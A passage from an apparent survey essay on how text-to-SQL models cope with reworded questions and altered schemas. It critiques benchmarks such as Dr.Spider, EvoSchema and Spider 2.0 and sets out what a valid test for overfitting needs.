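The number of columns a perturbation renames can change a model's score substantially. If a model handles any one renamed column 70% of the time, and each column is an independent risk, it would keep 70% of its accuracy on queries with one renamed column, 49% with two and 34% with three. DuoRAT's accuracy after renaming was 69% of its original level on Dr.Spider and 34% on ADVETA. The same ability to handle synonyms could produce both results. The match is partly luck, because queries vary in their number of columns and the two benchmarks use different metrics.

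ADVETA's result is closer to what would happen if a company renamed its whole schema, while Dr.Spider's is closer to how renaming a few columns would affect performance on the questions that use them.

Pi and colleagues also tested whether missed links explain the drop. They took ETA, another model trained on Spider, and gave it the correct links between the question's words and the schema:

| ETA, exact set match | Own links | Correct links |
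|---|---|---|
| Original tables | 70.8% | 75.2% |
| Columns added | 39.9% | 71.3% |
| Columns renamed | 27.6% | 55.7% |

With the correct links, the lookalike columns lowered the score by only 3.9 points, but renaming still lowered it by 19.5. In the remaining failures, ETA still used tables and columns whose names resemble words in the question, although its input marked the right ones.

This is better evidence of overfitting than the original drop. A model that simply didn't know a synonym would have had the information it lacked, yet ETA still followed the matching words. (It may also have learned in training that its own links are often wrong, and so discounted the correct ones.)

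### A word or a whole sentence

A word-level edit can replace "hometown" with "birthplace", while a sentence-level edit can ask for teachers who "were born in" a place. The sentence-level edit changes more of the question, so one might expect it to lower the model's accuracy more.

Judging by RAT-SQL's results, the number of words a perturbation changes is a poor guide to how hard it is. Spider-Syn makes about one alteration per question, according to *Solid-SQL* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2024), and it lowered RAT-SQL's exact set match by 21.5 points. Dr.Spider's Column-synonym set, which rewrites whole sentences as well as changing the word for a column, lowered execution accuracy by 21.2 points. Its Others set, which rewrites sentences but keeps the words for columns and values, lowered execution accuracy by 7.3 points. The questions and metrics differ, so these drops are only roughly comparable.

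Ma and Wang's word-level edits replace only phrases for SQL functions (for example, "the number of" becomes "the amount of") and leave column names unchanged. Across their nine systems, these edits changed the generated SQL for 21.1% of inputs, while putting "tell me" in front of a question changed it for 5.5%.

Some of the 21.1% reflects a harder question, because "the amount of" can mean a count or a sum, and the model has to infer which from the column type. Some of it reflects limited vocabulary. DuoRAT changed its SQL for 29.9% of these inputs when it used GloVe, an older set of word vectors, and for 12.4% when it used the large version of BERT. Overfitting to Spider is unlikely to explain this difference, since both versions trained on Spider but the one with BERT had learned more about English beforehand.

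### Who writes the new question

Hand-written rules change questions predictably but with little variety. Experts and crowd workers write more natural questions but cost more. Language models produce varied paraphrases cheaply, but these may be too easy. *Brittlebench* (2026), a general study of how changed prompts affect language models, finds that paraphrases written by a language model do little harm to scores and sometimes improve those of open models. Two suggested reasons are that such paraphrases standardise the language and that models do better on text written by models.

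Safarzadeh and colleagues deliberately made their paraphrases easier in one respect. They gave a language model the schema and the gold query, but not the original question, and asked for ten questions that the query would answer. Questions written this way should point to the right tables and columns more clearly than the originals. They stated this assumption as an inequality, in which the gold query is on average more probable given the new question than given the original.

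On 1,000 Spider questions with ten paraphrases each, accuracy fell anyway:

| Model | Original | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.5% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% | 42.5% |

Safarzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models are sensitive to wording even when schema linking is not the problem. They support this with a ratio, the rate of wrong or missing tables and columns in wrong answers divided by the rate in right answers. It averages 9.9 for the paraphrases and 13.7 for the originals. But the ratio could be lower for the paraphrases either because wrong answers have fewer schema errors or because right answers have more.

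A simpler explanation is that some paraphrases lost part of the request. One Spider question asks for each continent's ID, name and number of countries. Safarzadeh and colleagues present "What is the distribution of countries across different continents?" as a paraphrase with the same meaning. A model that returned only names and numbers would have answered the paraphrase sensibly, but would fail for leaving out the ID.

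The main check that the paraphrases kept their meaning was an automatic similarity score. Annotators found that pairs scoring above 0.6 kept the meaning, and more than 98% of the paraphrases did score above 0.6. Such a score detects a change of topic well, but two questions about countries and continents can be very similar and still require different columns. If 13% of the paraphrases no longer matched their gold queries, that alone could explain Llama 3.3 70B's 10-point loss.

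They also propose a correction for faulty paraphrases, which widens the measured accuracy into a range:

accuracy after ± (1 − confidence) × accuracy after

The confidence can come from human ratings or, as they suggest, from the similarity score. With the average similarity of 0.81, the range for Llama 3.3 70B is 54.2% to 79.6%. This includes its original 77.1%, so by this correction the drop could be zero. However, the range shouldn't be taken literally, because similarity isn't the probability that two questions match.

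Writing paraphrases from the gold query can also correct a faulty question. One Spider question has "stations" with a capacity between 5,000 and 10,000, which the paraphrases correctly change to "stadiums". On BIRD, which has many faulty questions, the method did little harm to accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B went from 59.5% to 59.7% on queries that use one table, from 56.5% to 52.1% on those with one join, and from 43.4% to 45.2% on those with two.

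### Typos, tenses and translations

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models on a wider range of noise in *LLM NL2SQL Robustness*. Their R-NL2SQL benchmark applies nine kinds of edit to 200 Spider questions. Four are surface noise: wrong letters from neighbouring keys, swapped letters, random capitals and misplaced spaces. The other five change the language by putting the question in the past tense, putting it in the future tense, changing word endings at random, translating it into Chinese, or translating it into Chinese and back.

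Five models answered these questions in a single pass: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and the older GPT-4.1. For a second test, Tu and colleagues edited 135 questions from Spider 2.0-lite, a version of Spider's much harder successor. In this test, the models worked as agents that could explore the database, run queries and correct their mistakes. GPT-4.1 scored only 12% to 15% as an agent, so Tu and colleagues left it out of the full comparison. They report averages over five runs because the models' output varied even at the least random setting.

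The models performed well on several of the edits. Tu and colleagues conclude that surface noise does more harm when a model answers in a single pass, while changes of language do more harm to agents. This may be partly because an agent can look up a misspelt value in the database.

The evidence for this contrast is thin, though. The two settings use different questions as well as different systems, as Tu and colleagues acknowledge. The single-pass results don't divide neatly either, because the three most harmful edits were keyboard typos, Chinese and back-translation, and the last two are changes of language. Averaging over runs also doesn't make up for the small number of questions. If an edit flips 10% of the answers, a net change of up to about 4 points on 200 questions, or 5 points on 135, could easily be chance.

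Several of the edits are also unsuitable for detecting overfitting. One original question asks in which year the two most common causes of traffic accidents "were" different from those in other years. The future-tense version asks in which year they "will be" different, which a database of past accidents can't answer. The keyboard-typo version contains "wtre thv two mosb sommou causes of trwffic accidents", which people can read only with effort. *Brittlebench* reports that typos and spacing errors lower even the largest models' scores by several points, so a fine-tuned model's trouble with them isn't evidence that it has overfitted to Spider.

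The amount of perturbation also matters. When Tu and colleagues edited only one sentence of each agent question instead of all of them, the changes of language did less harm. They swap neighbouring letters with a probability of 5%, but another group might use 10% under the same name. Such small differences in implementation make the results of separate studies hard to compare. *perturber* is meant to fix this by giving each of 68 perturbations a single definition.

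Tu and colleagues also gave the agents extra databases unrelated to the question. Accuracy fell, and it fell further when the extra databases had names similar to the correct database's name. This resembles the effect of ADVETA's lookalike columns, although the agents' models were not fine-tuned on Spider for the test.

### A different query with the same result

A model can also look fragile because of what the test counts as a change. *SQLStructEval* (2026) samples several queries for each question and records their most common structure. At least one paraphrase changed that structure for 180 of 200 Spider questions with GPT-5-mini and for 39 with Gemini 3 Pro.

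Many questions have several correct queries, so a change in query structure isn't in itself an error. A question is counted if any of its paraphrases has an effect, so the total can only rise with more paraphrases. Just reordering the tables or columns in the input changed GPT-5-mini's usual query structure for 128 questions, so much of its instability has little to do with wording.

Ma and Wang's test also counts changed queries, so it can penalize a model for writing an equivalent query in a different form. This was a smaller problem for the systems of 2021. Ma and Wang checked 500 of the changes by hand and found no pair of equivalent queries. Counting changes also has the opposite weakness, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a perfect score.

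### What a test for overfitting needs

A drop in accuracy points to overfitting only if the test can rule out the other causes. That takes four things.

**The edit must preserve the question's meaning**, or the gold query will be wrong for the new question. In *GLARE* (2026), a study of a system for querying explanations of machine-learning models, deleting words from the questions did the most damage of any edit, but it often removed information that any system would need. *TrustDABench* (2026), a benchmark for data analysis, keeps an altered item only if at least 90% of expert votes are for "valid", and about 86% of the items pass.

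**People must still be able to answer the question after the edit.** An edit can preserve the meaning but leave out something the solver needs. For example, a column called `is_dog` doesn't show how it stores "yes". Pi and colleagues make it a principle of ADVETA that human experts should write the correct query both before and after the change. The best check is to give people the same input as the model and have them write the query. Dr.Spider's annotators instead approved questions with the gold query beside them, which is easier because they already knew the answer.

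**There must be a control edit of similar size.** It should change about as much of the input without breaking the link under suspicion.

**A comparison model must not have trained on the source data.** If it loses as much accuracy as the fine-tuned model, the perturbation is probably hard for models in general.

The last two can be combined into one estimate:

excess loss = (target loss − control loss) for the fine-tuned model − (target loss − control loss) for the comparison model

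Dr.Spider has enough data to try this, with its Others set as the control, PICARD as the fine-tuned model and Codex as the comparison. The figures are in percentage points, calculated over the questions each model answered correctly before perturbation.

| Test set | PICARD's loss beyond Others | Codex's loss beyond Others | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-synonym | 26.9 | 8.5 | 18.4 |
| Column-carrier | 23.1 | 26.2 | −3.1 |
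| Column-attribute | 13.2 | 22.5 | −9.3 |

PICARD did badly on both Value-synonym and Column-carrier, but only the first looks like a weakness of its own. Replacing "the name of the tournament" with "which tournament" hurt Codex at least as much, so that edit is probably hard or ambiguous for any model. (Column-attribute has only 119 pairs, too few to say much.)

Even the 18.4 points do not isolate overfitting to Spider, because PICARD and Codex differ in much more than fine-tuning, including PICARD's reliance on value hints.

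### How the benchmarks measure up

| Benchmark | Check on meaning | Control edit | Models not fine-tuned on Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Teql | fixed rules | edits to unused columns | none |
| ADVETA | second annotator | none for renaming | none |
| Dr.Spider | annotators with SQL expertise | Others, for questions only | Codex |
| SQL2NL | mostly similarity scores | none | all |
| R-NL2SQL | none described for each item | several edits, not matched in size | all |

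Dr.Spider comes closest to meeting the requirements, but its database sets have no control. MT-Teql's renaming of unused columns could serve as one, because it adds an equally unfamiliar name to the schema but leaves the needed column unchanged. DuoRAT's score barely changed under that edit but fell 20 points when the query used the renamed column, so the unfamiliar name alone did not cause the drop. Running both edits on the same tables, with an untuned model for comparison, would be a much better test than either benchmark is now.

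SQL2NL and R-NL2SQL test only general models, so they can show that current systems are sensitive to wording but not whether fine-tuning on Spider made any model more sensitive. SPENCE also has no fine-tuned model, but it does vary the strength of the perturbation by ranking its paraphrases by grammatical distance.

A good score also needs checking. *GLARE* includes a baseline made of fixed text patterns, which looks robust to most changes of grammar only because it never analyses grammar. Dr.Spider's query sets guard against this by changing the meaning.

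All five benchmarks use rules, reviewers or similarity scores to keep their questions answerable, rather than having people answer the edited questions. A test with people would not need to be large, since five graduate students were enough to expose the problem with GeoQuery's "major" cities.

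## Does robustness carry over to new perturbations and new databases?

Training on altered examples makes text-to-SQL models more robust to the kinds of alteration they trained on, but helps much less with other kinds. Transfer to new databases needs separate tests, because a model could handle every rewording of Spider's questions and still fail on hospital records. Dr.Spider can't test for this failure because all its databases are Spider's own or edited copies of them.

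### Ten ways to change a schema

*EvoSchema* changes the schemas of BIRD's databases but keeps every question the same. It adds, removes, renames, splits or merges either columns or tables, for ten kinds of change in total. One merge, for example, combines a table of patients with a table of their laboratory results, so the new gold query no longer needs a join. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made most of the changes. About 30% of the tables they split or merged were of poor quality, so people spent roughly 175 hours checking those items in the test data, but nobody checked the training data.

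Besides execution accuracy, the benchmark has a table match score and a column match score. For tables, precision is the share of the tables in the predicted query that belong there, and recall is the share of the needed tables that the query includes. The score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a question needs one table and the model joins three, recall is 1 but precision is 1/3, so the score is 0.5. The column score works the same way.

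The team fine-tuned four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, once on BIRD's ordinary training data and once with altered schemas added. The table gives execution accuracy for one of them, Code Llama, and for GPT-4, which had no fine-tuning. (When a needed table is missing, no correct query exists, so that change has no row.)

| Change | Code Llama, ordinary training | Code Llama, altered schemas added | GPT-4 |
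|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 57% | 47% |
| Columns added | 57% | 55% | 46% |
| Columns removed | 59% | 57% | 47% |
| Columns renamed | 54% | 52% | 45% |
| Columns split | 41% | 62% | 46% |
| Columns merged | 70% | 70% | 68% |
| Tables added | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| Tables renamed | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Tables split | 38% | 46% | 47% |
| Tables merged | 43% | 45% | 45% |

*EvoSchema* concludes that changes to tables do more harm than changes to columns. This is true of adding, splitting and merging tables, which cost the ordinary Code Llama 15 to 20 points. Renaming a table cost it only 2, so the trouble seems to come from having to choose and join different tables. The rows cover different numbers of questions, but GPT-4 lost at most 2 points on any of the table changes, so harder questions are a poor explanation for Code Llama's losses. (The sets with split and merged columns have only 37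 and 44 questions, too few to say much.)

Training on altered schemas raised Llama 3's table match score from 55.1 to 88.5 when the schema had extra tables, which is the paper's headline gain of 33 points. Llama 3's execution accuracy on the same change rose by 15 points, and the largest such rise among the four models was 19. On the simpler column changes, most of the models lost 1 to 3 points.

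Some of those small losses may come from reasonable answers being marked wrong. One question asks which group the superhero A-Bomb belongs to. The gold query returns `race`, but the model trained on altered schemas returned `team_affiliation`, which looks like at least as good an answer. If GPT-3.5 added that column, the edit made the question ambiguous.

### Joining every table in sight

The ordinary models did badly with extra tables because the team had trained them on inputs containing only the tables that the gold query needs. They learned to join every table in the input, which works on all such examples but fails when any table is irrelevant. They clearly overfit to the format of the training input rather than to anything in BIRD's questions.

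To test this explanation, the team trained another copy of Code Llama on the original data with irrelevant tables added to the input. Here are the table match scores:

| Change | Ordinary training | Irrelevant tables added | All kinds of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 | 87.7 | 90.4 |
| Tables added | 57.9 | 88.0 | 89.5 |
| Tables split | 72.0 | 67.3 | 81.6 |
| Tables merged | 85.3 | 83.6 | 87.0 |
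| Columns renamed | 85.3 | 81.9 | 85.1 |

Adding irrelevant tables fixed that one weakness almost completely and made the model slightly worse at everything else.

In the main comparison, the models had trained on every kind of change they were tested on. The training and test changes also came from much the same procedure, so the gains could partly be a fit to that procedure. A smaller experiment with Code Llama left a whole family of changes out of training. With extra tables, the ordinary model's table match score was 57.9. Training on column changes alone raised it only to 58.9, while training on both column and table changes raised it to 89.0. With split tables, the corresponding scores were 72.0, 73.3 and 80.7. Similarly, training on table changes alone didn't help with renamed columns.

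A fairer test would leave one kind of perturbation out of training at a time, for example by training on split tables and testing on merged ones, but *EvoSchema* does not include such a test.

The team also tried to teach Code Llama to refuse when the schema lacks a table or column that the question needs. It then refused correctly about 84% of the time, but it refused 7.8% of the original, answerable questions too. With extra tables in the input, wrong refusals fell to 0.4%, probably because many training examples that called for refusal had a table missing, so the model had learned to treat a short list of tables as a sign to refuse.

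Filtering the schema doesn't require altered training data. In a hand-judged sample, the ordinary Code Llama answered 46% of questions correctly when the schema had extra tables. When GPT-4o first picked the relevant tables and columns, the same model reached 57%, and with altered training data it reached 62%. The filter's gain can't come from fitting the model to the way the test's perturbations were generated, since filtering involves no training on altered data. But the filter sometimes discarded columns the query needed, and accuracy on schemas with merged columns fell from 70% to 66%.

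### Training on more varied questions

Saparina and Lapata had tried a similar remedy for questions in *Improving Generalization in Semantic Parsing by Increasing Natural Language Variation*. They asked ChatGPT to reword Spider's training questions using seven instructions, such as to simplify a question, hide unnecessary details or use synonyms. One original question, about the name and credits of the course that uses the largest classroom, specified in brackets that "largest" referred to capacity. ChatGPT reworded it as "What course is taught in the biggest classroom and what are its credits?" The nearly 8,000 new questions cost about $7.50, and 6 of the 100 that the researchers checked were wrong.

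They trained T5-3B, PICARD and RESDSQL with and without the reworded questions. RESDSQL first picks the relevant parts of the schema, then drafts the query's outline. In this table, each arrow goes from the result of ordinary training to the result of training with the reworded questions.

| System | Spider development set | Dr.Spider, reworded questions | GeoQuery | KaggleDBQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
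| T5-3B | 74.4% → 75.3% | 58.9% → 62.7% | 54.4% → 60.4% | 27.3% → 30.3% |
| PICARD | 79.3% → 79.3% | 65.0% → 68.3% | 56.6% → 62.6% | 30.1% → 32.7% |
| RESDSQL | 84.1% → 84.0% | 69.3% → 72.5% | 56.6% → 59.3% | 31.8% → 34.1% |

On Dr.Spider's question sets, PICARD's drop shrank from 11.0 points to 8.4 and RESDSQL's from 15.4 to 12.1, while their scores before perturbation barely changed. Spider's own development set would therefore have shown almost none of this benefit. Both kinds of training used the same databases and gold queries, so the narrow wording of Spider's training questions probably caused at least a fifth of these two systems' losses. A better set of rewordings might have reduced the losses further.

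Dr.Spider is a better test of transfer here than *EvoSchema*'s main comparison, because a different language model wrote its paraphrases under different instructions. The kinds of change still overlap, since both sets of paraphrases use synonyms and leave out column names.

The gains on other datasets are uneven. On KaggleDBQA, most of the improvement for T5-3B and PICARD came from one database, about hip-hop torrents. Their average score on the other seven databases rose by less than a point.

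Saparina and Lapata also trained T5-3B on narrower sets of new questions, matched in size to their own:

| Added training questions | Dr.Spider, reworded questions | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | 54.4% |
| Synonyms from Spider-Syn | 59.2% | 49.5% |
| Edits from MT-Teql | 62.0% | 47.8% |
| One ChatGPT instruction | 60.4% | 40.7% |
| All seven instructions | 63.2% | 60.4% |

(The paper prints both 62.7% and 63.2% for the full mixture on Dr.Spider.)

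Training on hand-picked synonyms barely helped with Dr.Spider's paraphrases, and every narrow training set lowered the score on GeoQuery. Only the full mixture helped on both. As with the schema changes, training on one kind of variation did not produce general robustness, and the variety of the training data mattered more than its quantity.

### Build a test, train for it, repeat

*SQLSpace* criticises the usual way of handling such weaknesses. Researchers find a failure, build a challenge set for it by hand, optimise models until scores on that set are near the maximum, and then look for the next failure. This is expensive, and a high score may show only that the models have learned that particular set. *EvoSchema* follows the first steps of this cycle within a single paper, designing the changes and then training models on them.

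*SQLSpace* instead looks for weak points without specifying them in advance. For each of 10,697 examples from existing datasets, GPT-4o described the grammar of the question, the structure of the query and the reasoning that connects them. Language models and the researchers used these descriptions to extract 187 yes-or-no features, such as "uses exact column names" and "requires domain knowledge". GPT-4o then marked which features each question in the Spider and BIRD development sets has, and an algorithm grouped questions with similar features into 14 clusters.

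The researchers tested 13 models on these questions. GPT-4o answered 87.8% correctly in a cluster of simple queries that filter on one column, but 27.4% in a cluster with complicated conditions and technical jargon, where every other model also did poorly. Of the 230 questions in that harder cluster, 223 come from BIRD, so the low scores partly reflect BIRD's difficulty. But GPT-4o scored 43.7% on BIRD as a whole, so the cluster is harder than BIRD's average.

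Clustering can show where a model is weak but not why, because questions in different clusters differ in many ways at once. The features are also unreliable. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found that GPT-4o had marked them correctly only 73% of the time. The method seems most useful for deciding which controlled edits to test next.

### From Spider's variants to hospital records

*Reward-SQL* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of transfer. The tests it calls "robustness-level" are Spider-DK, Spider-Syn and Spider-Realistic, which keep Spider's databases or close versions of them. Its cross-domain tests are ScienceBenchmark, with databases on research policy, astrophysics and cancer, and EHRSQL, with hospital records.

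Their own system is a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on Spider and BIRD. It builds a query from small intermediate queries, running each one before it writes the next. A second model scores these steps during training and when the system chooses among finished answers. The table gives average accuracy when each model made eight attempts per question and either a vote or the scoring model picked the final answer.

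| Model | Spider variants (3) | New domains (2) | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-SQL, 8B | 78.5% | 44.5% | 64.9% |
| Arctic-SQL, 7B | 76.5% | 46.4% | 64.4% |
| SQL-R1, 7B | 75.5% | 45.3% | 63.4% |
| OmniSQL, 7B | 74.3% | 45.7% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, untuned | 70.3% | 44.1% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.6% | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 68.0% | 52.2% | 61.6% |

Reward-SQL has the highest overall average only because three of the five benchmarks are variants of Spider. Among the four specialised models, it ranks first on those variants and last on the new domains. The gaps between the models are small, though, and set-up affects scores more. OmniSQL, for example, scores 68.2% on Spider-DK here but 76.1% in *VCoT-SQL*'s table.

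Zhang and colleagues explain the weak results on new domains as overfitting. In their view, the extra training ties a model to particular schemas and terms, which makes it worse elsewhere. Their own table gives little support for this. Arctic-SQL, SQL-R1 and OmniSQL all started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and all three score slightly above it on the new domains. With a single attempt per question, they lead it by 8 to 10 points. Training on text-to-SQL data therefore doesn't seem to have damaged them. GPT-4-Turbo and DeepSeek-V3 are much larger and probably know more medicine and astronomy, which could explain their lead. (The table has no row for untuned Qwen3-8B, so the same check isn't possible for Reward-SQL itself.)

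The claim that these small models beat much larger ones on Spider's variants is also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues list GPT-4o at 62.3% on Spider-Syn, but it scored 74.2% in *VCoT-SQL*'s tests. The lower figure is probably test-suite accuracy, a stricter metric. On Spider-DK, where all the models appear to be scored on the same metric, Reward-SQL's 73.1% is one point above GPT-4-Turbo's 72.1% and slightly below the 73.6% of untuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

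### Training on BIRD, testing on Spider

Sheng and Xu (2025), in *SLM-SQL*, trained five very small models, of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, which gained 25 points on average on Spider's test set. Sheng and Xu present this as generalisation from BIRD, but before the reinforcement learning on BIRD, the models had trained on a large synthetic collection that also includes Spider's training set.

Measuring the effect of the reinforcement learning step alone is a fairer test of transfer. On BIRD, the step raised the smallest model's accuracy by 5.4 points and the largest model's by 4.2. On Spider's test set, the smallest model gained 2.8 points and the largest lost 0.1.

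*DualSQL* (2026) gives a clearer result because it used only BIRD for fine-tuning. Qwen3-4B rose from 59.6% to 68.0% on BIRD and from 78.9% to 81.9% on Spider. An 8-billion-parameter version gained 8.7 points on BIRD and 3.8 on Spider. The gains on Spider may be smaller largely because the models had less room to improve there. Training removed 21% of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers on BIRD and 14% on Spider, and 22% and 18% of the larger model's. By that measure, most of what these models learned from BIRD was useful on Spider too.

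Annotation mistakes in the training data may limit how much carries over. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) compares two versions of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one trained on BIRD's original examples and the other on corrected examples. The corrected data raised accuracy by 11.0% and 16.1% on two cleaned-up versions of BIRD. It also helped on Spider 2.0, which the training data did not include, and this suggests that the gains did not come only from learning the new annotators' habits.

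### Do the rankings agree?

Rankings on Spider are a fair guide to rankings on BIRD when the models differ widely in ability. *SQLSpace* reports both scores for its 13 models, using the same prompt, and the rank correlation between them is 0.82. There are large exceptions. For example, Granite-code-8B beats GPT-3.5 on Spider, 68.8% to 62.1%, but trails it on BIRD, 16.6% to 33.9%.

The four specialised models in the *Reward-SQL* comparison rank in the same order on Spider's variants as on BIRD, where they score 68.5%, 66.8%, 65.1% and 63.8%. With only four models, the two orders would match by chance one time in 24. At least three of the models had also trained on BIRD, so it was hardly a new database for these models. The order was quite different on the medical and scientific databases, on which none of them had trained.

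Spider 2.0 is a much bigger step. Its Snow track has 547 questions on 152 databases, which contain 7,860 tables and are hosted on the commercial platform Snowflake. The correct query can exceed 100 lines. Too few systems have scores on both Spider's variants and Spider 2.0 to compare rankings fully yet. *Agentic-SQL Revisited* omitted a Spider 2.0 table because the systems it surveys had not published comparable results.

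The few available comparisons suggest that scores on Spider's variants predict very little about scores on Spider 2.0. CodeS-15B, which was fine-tuned for text-to-SQL, scored 75.1% on Dr.Spider's changed examples, well above PICARD, but 0.00% on the Snow track of the leaderboard on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* site. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and GPT-4o score almost the same on Spider-Syn, at 73.7% and 74.2%, though these results come from different papers. With the same agent on Spider 2.0-Snow, Qwen scores 5.48% and GPT-4o 12.98%.

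Overfitting from fine-tuning can't be the main reason for scores near zero, because methods that prompt a general model also score near zero. With GPT-4o, DIN-SQL scores 0.00%, although it did well on Spider, and DAIL-SQL scores 2.20%. Both methods were designed for small schemas that fit easily in a prompt, whereas the agent can explore the database and try several queries.

### What a high score on Spider 2.0 means

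*Spider 2.0*, the paper that introduced the benchmark of the same name, reported that its agent solved 21.3% of the tasks. By May 2026, the top system on the benchmark's Snow track had reached 96.70%, according to a leaderboard snapshot in *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (Varadharajan, Yadav and colleagues, 2026).

These scores are poor evidence that a model can handle a database it has never seen. QUVI, which reached 94.15% with Gemini 3 Pro, led all three tracks by February 2026, according to *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026). It relies on a prepared description of each database, which defines the business terms, the formulas behind them and the links between tables. The QUVI paper, *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026), acknowledges that simpler methods on the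 leaderboard lack this knowledge, so the score reflects the whole system, not just the language model. A company could sensibly prepare such a description for its own data, but the database would then not be new to the system in the way that Spider's test databases were new to PICARD.

Developers have also been able to tune their systems to the test. XLANG Lab announced in December 2024 that it would release gold answers so that teams could score themselves, though Varadharajan and colleagues found public answers for only 120 of the 547 Snow questions. Jin and colleagues found faults in more than 60% of the Snow examples they checked. A system that scores 96.7% must therefore be matching many questionable answers, unless the maintainers have since corrected most of the faults or the faults rarely affect the result. The scoring also keeps changing. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) explains that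 many tasks have several valid queries with different correct results, so older and newer scores may not be strictly comparable.

Varadharajan and colleagues tested three Spider 2.0 systems on a database with a different structure. The database has 900 test questions and belongs to DevRev, a software company where several of the researchers work. The schema in Spider 2.0-Snow lists plain columns, whereas one cell in DevRev's database can hold a list of records, such as the issues and other tickets linked to a support ticket. A query has to unpack the list and select the right type of link before it can join anything.

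| System | Spider 2.0-Snow | DevRev |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SQL | 73.13% | 27.2% |
| FlexSQL | 65.45% | 37.1% |
| ReFoRCE | 62.89% | 29.1% |

All three systems scored at least 28 points lower on DevRev than on Spider 2.0, and the best system on Spider 2.0 became the worst on DevRev. The two columns use different metrics, since a language model judged the DevRev answers. The researchers' own system scored 91.7%, but they designed it for this kind of database, so the comparison favours it.

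Their breakdown of that system suggests why the others did badly. It got 38.2% right in a single attempt with no additional tools, and adding a step that selects the relevant tables raised this to 46.6%. Classifying the error in each query that did not run, then giving the model a specific instruction for repairing it, raised accuracy to 86.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from these repairs. The other systems may have understood many of the questions but lacked practice with the SQL needed to unpack nested lists.
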